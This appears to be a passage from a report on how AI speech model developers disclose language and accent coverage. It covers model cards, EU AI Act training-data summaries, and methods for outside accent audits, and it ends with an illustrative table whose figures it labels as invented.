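In 2022, OpenAI published Whisper's training hours and error rates for each language. In its guide to the hosted version, it also explained that it listed only languages with a word error rate below 50% as supported. That is a very low standard, but users knew what being listed meant.

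The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has no such inventory, but it reports a test of different voices. OpenAI had speech software read questions to the model in three standard voices and in 27 English voices based on people from many countries. On four sets of questions, covering trivia, academic subjects and sentence completion, the model did slightly worse with the 27 voices, but the difference wasn't significant. OpenAI also found that the voice didn't affect which requests the model refused.

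This was a sensible design, similar to the same-words tests that outside researchers use. Its main weakness is that it pools the 27 voices. If the model's accuracy fell by 20 points for one of them, the average would fall by only 0.7 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does not repeat the test and compares languages only in writing. GPT-5 took text and images as input, so this doesn't show that OpenAI stopped testing its voice models. Outside researchers found that gpt-realtime-2 made extra errors when answering Mandarin-accented voices, which is a good reason to repeat the test for each new voice model.

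Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) is the model card for Google's transcription and live translation models. Its training data section refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentions speech as one kind of training data but doesn't give hours or languages.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Live Translate's language detection "can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages, or rapid language switches". Researchers have found similar problems in other language identifiers. Knowing this, users can first try setting the language by hand when detection fails. But the card gives no error rates, so they can't tell whether the problem affects one sentence in five or one in 500.

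Google's developer guide *Audio transcription* lists the languages for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It divides English into British, Indian and American, and the only Arabic it lists is Egyptian. It includes Hausa but not Yoruba, Igbo, Tamil or Urdu.

Some entries look like mistakes. Indian English appears twice with the same code, and Aromanian, a relative of Romanian, appears as a kind of Bulgarian. The guide's sample program sets the language to European Spanish, which isn't in the table. The guide advertises more than 85 "locales", and Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* advertises more than 85 languages, but the table has 84 entries for 77 languages. The model may therefore support languages that the table omits, so a user who can't find Tamil there has to test the model on it to find out.

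The announcement also says the model handles regional accents and dialects "seamlessly". Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* makes a similar claim for "major languages" such as English, French, Turkish and Japanese. The published average WER for recorded speech, 2.6%, comes from an independent testing company, Artificial Analysis, but it isn't broken down by accent.

**Meta.** Meta published far more about Omnilingual ASR than the other companies have about their current products. Keren and colleagues describe the sources and hours of its training speech and report how many languages fall below a stated error rate. That information doesn't cover Meta's other models. In the Qwen team's 60-language test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had an average WER of 23.6%, compared with 7.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Qwen team competes with Meta and may not have used the best settings for Muse Spark, so Meta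 would do well to publish its own results.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes the training data by origin, such as the web, licensed sources and users who agreed to share their conversations, but gives no amounts by language. The model took text and images as input, so one wouldn't expect a count of speech. Elizabeth Kelly acknowledged in 2026 that the company's products lag in many African languages. Her statement was more candid than most lists of supported languages, but she gave no figures.

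### Regional voices and regional listening

In November 2026, Google added 66 regional voices to the Gemini app. The update concerns how Gemini speaks, but *Google adds 66 regional dialects to Gemini* (Cooper, 2026) might suggest that Gemini had learned to understand 66 more dialects. *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) uses the more accurate term "regional voices".

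*Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the new voices cover American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. The British ones include Geordie, Scouse and Northern Irish. Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and chose not to exaggerate regional differences. Most of these voices therefore differ by accent in the sense used here, since the changes Keverenge describes don't involve dialect words or grammar.

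Gemini's ability to speak with a Geordie accent doesn't show that it can understand people from Newcastle. A company can build a voice from a few speakers, or even one, whereas a recogniser has to work for many people of different ages on different phones. The Qwen team lists Beijing dialect among the kinds of speech that Qwen3.8-Omni can produce but not among those it can take as input, although the "Chinese" entry in the input list probably covers it.

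Google has made separate claims about speech input. *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the app's microphone began to accept more than 70 languages, including mixtures of them in one request. Google promised that an earlier update would help Gemini Live, the app's conversation mode, "better understand multiple languages, dialects or accents", according to TechRadar's *Free Gemini Live update brings better conversation skills and understanding of accents*. Nobody can check that improvement without error rates from before and after the update.

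On 2 December, Google announced the next generation of these models. The summary in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) advertises more than 2,000 voices, another number that describes the speech the models produce.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers have to name their large public datasets, describe their licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the internet domains from which they took the most content. They give the amount of each kind of data, such as text or audio, as a broad range.

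The template also asks for the linguistic characteristics of the training data as a whole, and for other features such as regional or demographic ones. It doesn't ask for hours by language or for error rates. A developer could probably answer with a phrase like the Qwen team's "more than 20 languages" and a list of those languages. The list would be an improvement on the phrase alone, but it wouldn't show how much speech there was in each language, or which accents were included.

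The list of public datasets may be more useful to someone checking coverage. If a summary names Common Voice, for example, anyone can look up how many hours that collection has in each language. This gives an upper limit on what the model could have learned about a small language from that source.

The duty applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it covers models that anyone can download. It probably doesn't apply to ordinary speech recognisers. The Commission's guidelines from the same month use a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A speech-text model such as Qwen3.8-Omni would normally count as general-purpose.

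The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or marks exams, come closer to requiring results by group. They require technical documentation to cover accuracy for the specific groups of people a system is meant for. They don't mention accent, but an interview-scoring tool for multilingual applicants would be hard to document properly without reporting accuracy by accent. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

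New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit could indirectly reveal an accent problem that affected one ethnic group more than others, but it could miss one that affected only some people within a category. For example, if a tool gave low scores to recent immigrants from Nigeria but not to Black Americans, combining the two groups would hide most of the difference.

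### An audit from outside

Outsiders can test a coverage claim without seeing the training data. They can start by comparing the list of supported languages with the published inventory, if there is one, and with the published test results, as in the table for Qwen3.8-Omni.

The auditors next need to choose which languages and varieties to test. A language that is listed but untested is an obvious candidate. For Qwen3.8-Omni, that might be Tamil. Among unlisted languages, Yoruba would be a good choice for both Qwen and Google because it has tens of millions of speakers. The auditors should also include varieties that a broad label hides, such as Nigerian English or Moroccan Arabic, and a standard variety for comparison. They should publish their choices before running the test. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that the auditors tried 30 varieties and reported the worst three.

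The test needs recordings that the developer has never had, from enough speakers to give a narrow confidence interval. Auditors should run it twice, once with automatic language detection and once with the language set by hand, because many users will never open the settings. They should also record the model version and the date, since a company can change a hosted model at any time.

The report should count requests that fail altogether. In the Qwen team's test of long recordings, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a success rate of 85% and a WER of 12.9%, while Qwen3.8-Omni had a success rate of 96% and a WER of 9.3%. Publishing both figures is good practice because a model that failed on the hardest recordings would look more accurate than it was if auditors calculated the WER from successful requests only.

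#### Reporting by group

Beyene and colleagues show that an overall score can hide differences between regions. They tested two models, both now old, on FLEURS and reported the average CER for each region. These are some of the results.

| Region | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18.0% | 60.1% |
| Americas and Oceania | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| South Asia | 7.7% | 35.1% |
| East Asia | 13.9% | 23.2% |
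| Western, northern and southern Europe | 7.3% | 12.4% |
| All languages | 10.3% | 30.1% |

GPT-4o's overall CER was 30.1%, half its rate for African languages and more than twice its rate for western European ones. Gemini's results were more even, but its CER was still about two and a half times as high for African languages as for western European ones.

Regions are too broad for most decisions. Africa includes Swahili, which models often transcribe fairly well, and many languages that they hardly recognise. The East Asian scores also need care because a Chinese character usually represents a whole syllable, so one wrong character is a bigger mistake than one wrong letter in Spanish. An audit should publish a row of scores for each variety and compare them with the scores for the closest standard variety in the same script.

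#### Asking for corrections

Before publication, the auditors should send the developer their method, the scores and a sample of the transcripts, and allow a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, for a reply. The developer may find a mistake, since the way a tester runs someone else's model can double its error rate, as the two scores for Gemini 3 Pro on Hindi showed. The auditors should publish the developer's reply, but the developer shouldn't be able to delay the report beyond the fixed period.

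There is some evidence from face analysis that companies improve their software when an audit names them. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit found that software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the software and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group. The comparison involves only five companies, so other differences between them could explain the result. Speech gaps may also take longer to close if the developer has to record people first.

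Auditors should use new speakers for the second test, in case the developer has trained on the recordings from the first one.

An audit like this can show that a gap exists, but usually not what caused it. It does let outsiders ask a narrow question, such as how many hours of Nigerian English the training data contains and how many people recorded them. A narrow question is much harder to deflect than a general request for openness.

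### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers have commercial reasons to keep training data secret. A detailed inventory could show competitors which recordings a company bought, and a list of sources could help copyright owners sue. These are stronger reasons to withhold the names of sources than the hours of speech in each variety. OpenAI published hours by language for Whisper, as Zhu and colleagues did for OmniVoice. A company that considers exact hours too revealing could publish ranges, such as 10 to 100 hours. Developers have even less reason to withhold error rates, since outsiders can measure those anyway.

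Privacy matters most for the smallest groups. If an entry for a village dialect lists three speakers, one of them a woman over 80, her neighbours would know who she is. If the recordings are public, they could also find everything she said. A developer can avoid this by merging groups of fewer than ten speakers and leaving out combinations of age, gender and place. European data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive, which is another reason to record accents only when speakers volunteer them. A developer can still publish a total for the variety.

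Counting hours by language is cheap if the labels exist, but estimating accents costs more because it requires human listeners. A test set with six minutes of speech from each of 100 people would contain ten hours per variety. At the NaijaVoices project's price of $345 an hour, that would cost about $3,450 per variety, or roughly $390,000 for all 113 varieties on Qwen's list. The actual price per hour would probably be higher, because the developer would have to find 100 speakers for such short recordings. A large company can afford this but a volunteer project can't, so a rule that treated both alike might discourage small projects from publishing at all.

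If a developer had to publish an error rate for every language on its list, the easiest response to a bad result would be to remove the language. Speakers of that language would then know less about the model, even though it hadn't changed. A better rule would let the developer keep the language on the list and mark it "tested, high error rate" or "not tested".

A developer that can publish only error rates or a full inventory of its training data should therefore start with the error rates. But an error rate doesn't show whether more recordings would help, and a community needs to know that before it spends months collecting them. To judge this, the community also needs to know how many hours of its language are in the training data, how many speakers were recorded and what type of speech was used.

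### An entry for one variety

All of this fits in a short table. The figures below are invented. They continue the earlier example in which cleaning removed most of a minority accent's hours, and here that accent is Nigerian English. The effective number of speakers is low because ten podcast hosts recorded nearly half of the remaining hours.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variety | English as spoken in Nigeria (en-NG), listed as "English" |
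| Training speech | About 126 hours after cleaning (95% interval 99 to 153), estimated by Nigerian listeners from 5,000 random clips |
| Speakers | About 300; effective number 42 |
| Type of speech | 104 hours of podcasts and interviews, 22 hours of reading; no phone calls, no synthetic speech |
| Transcripts | Machine-made; people corrected 10 hours |
| Test | Phone conversations with 200 people who are not in the training data; language detected automatically |
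| Word error rate | 16.2% (95% interval 14.8% to 17.6%) |
| Same test, American English | 8.1% (95% interval 7.4% to 8.8%) |
| Known failures | Misspells many Yoruba and Igbo names; sometimes detects the wrong language in clips under three seconds; drops words when speakers switch to Pidgin |
| Not tested | Children, people over 70, speakers from the far north |
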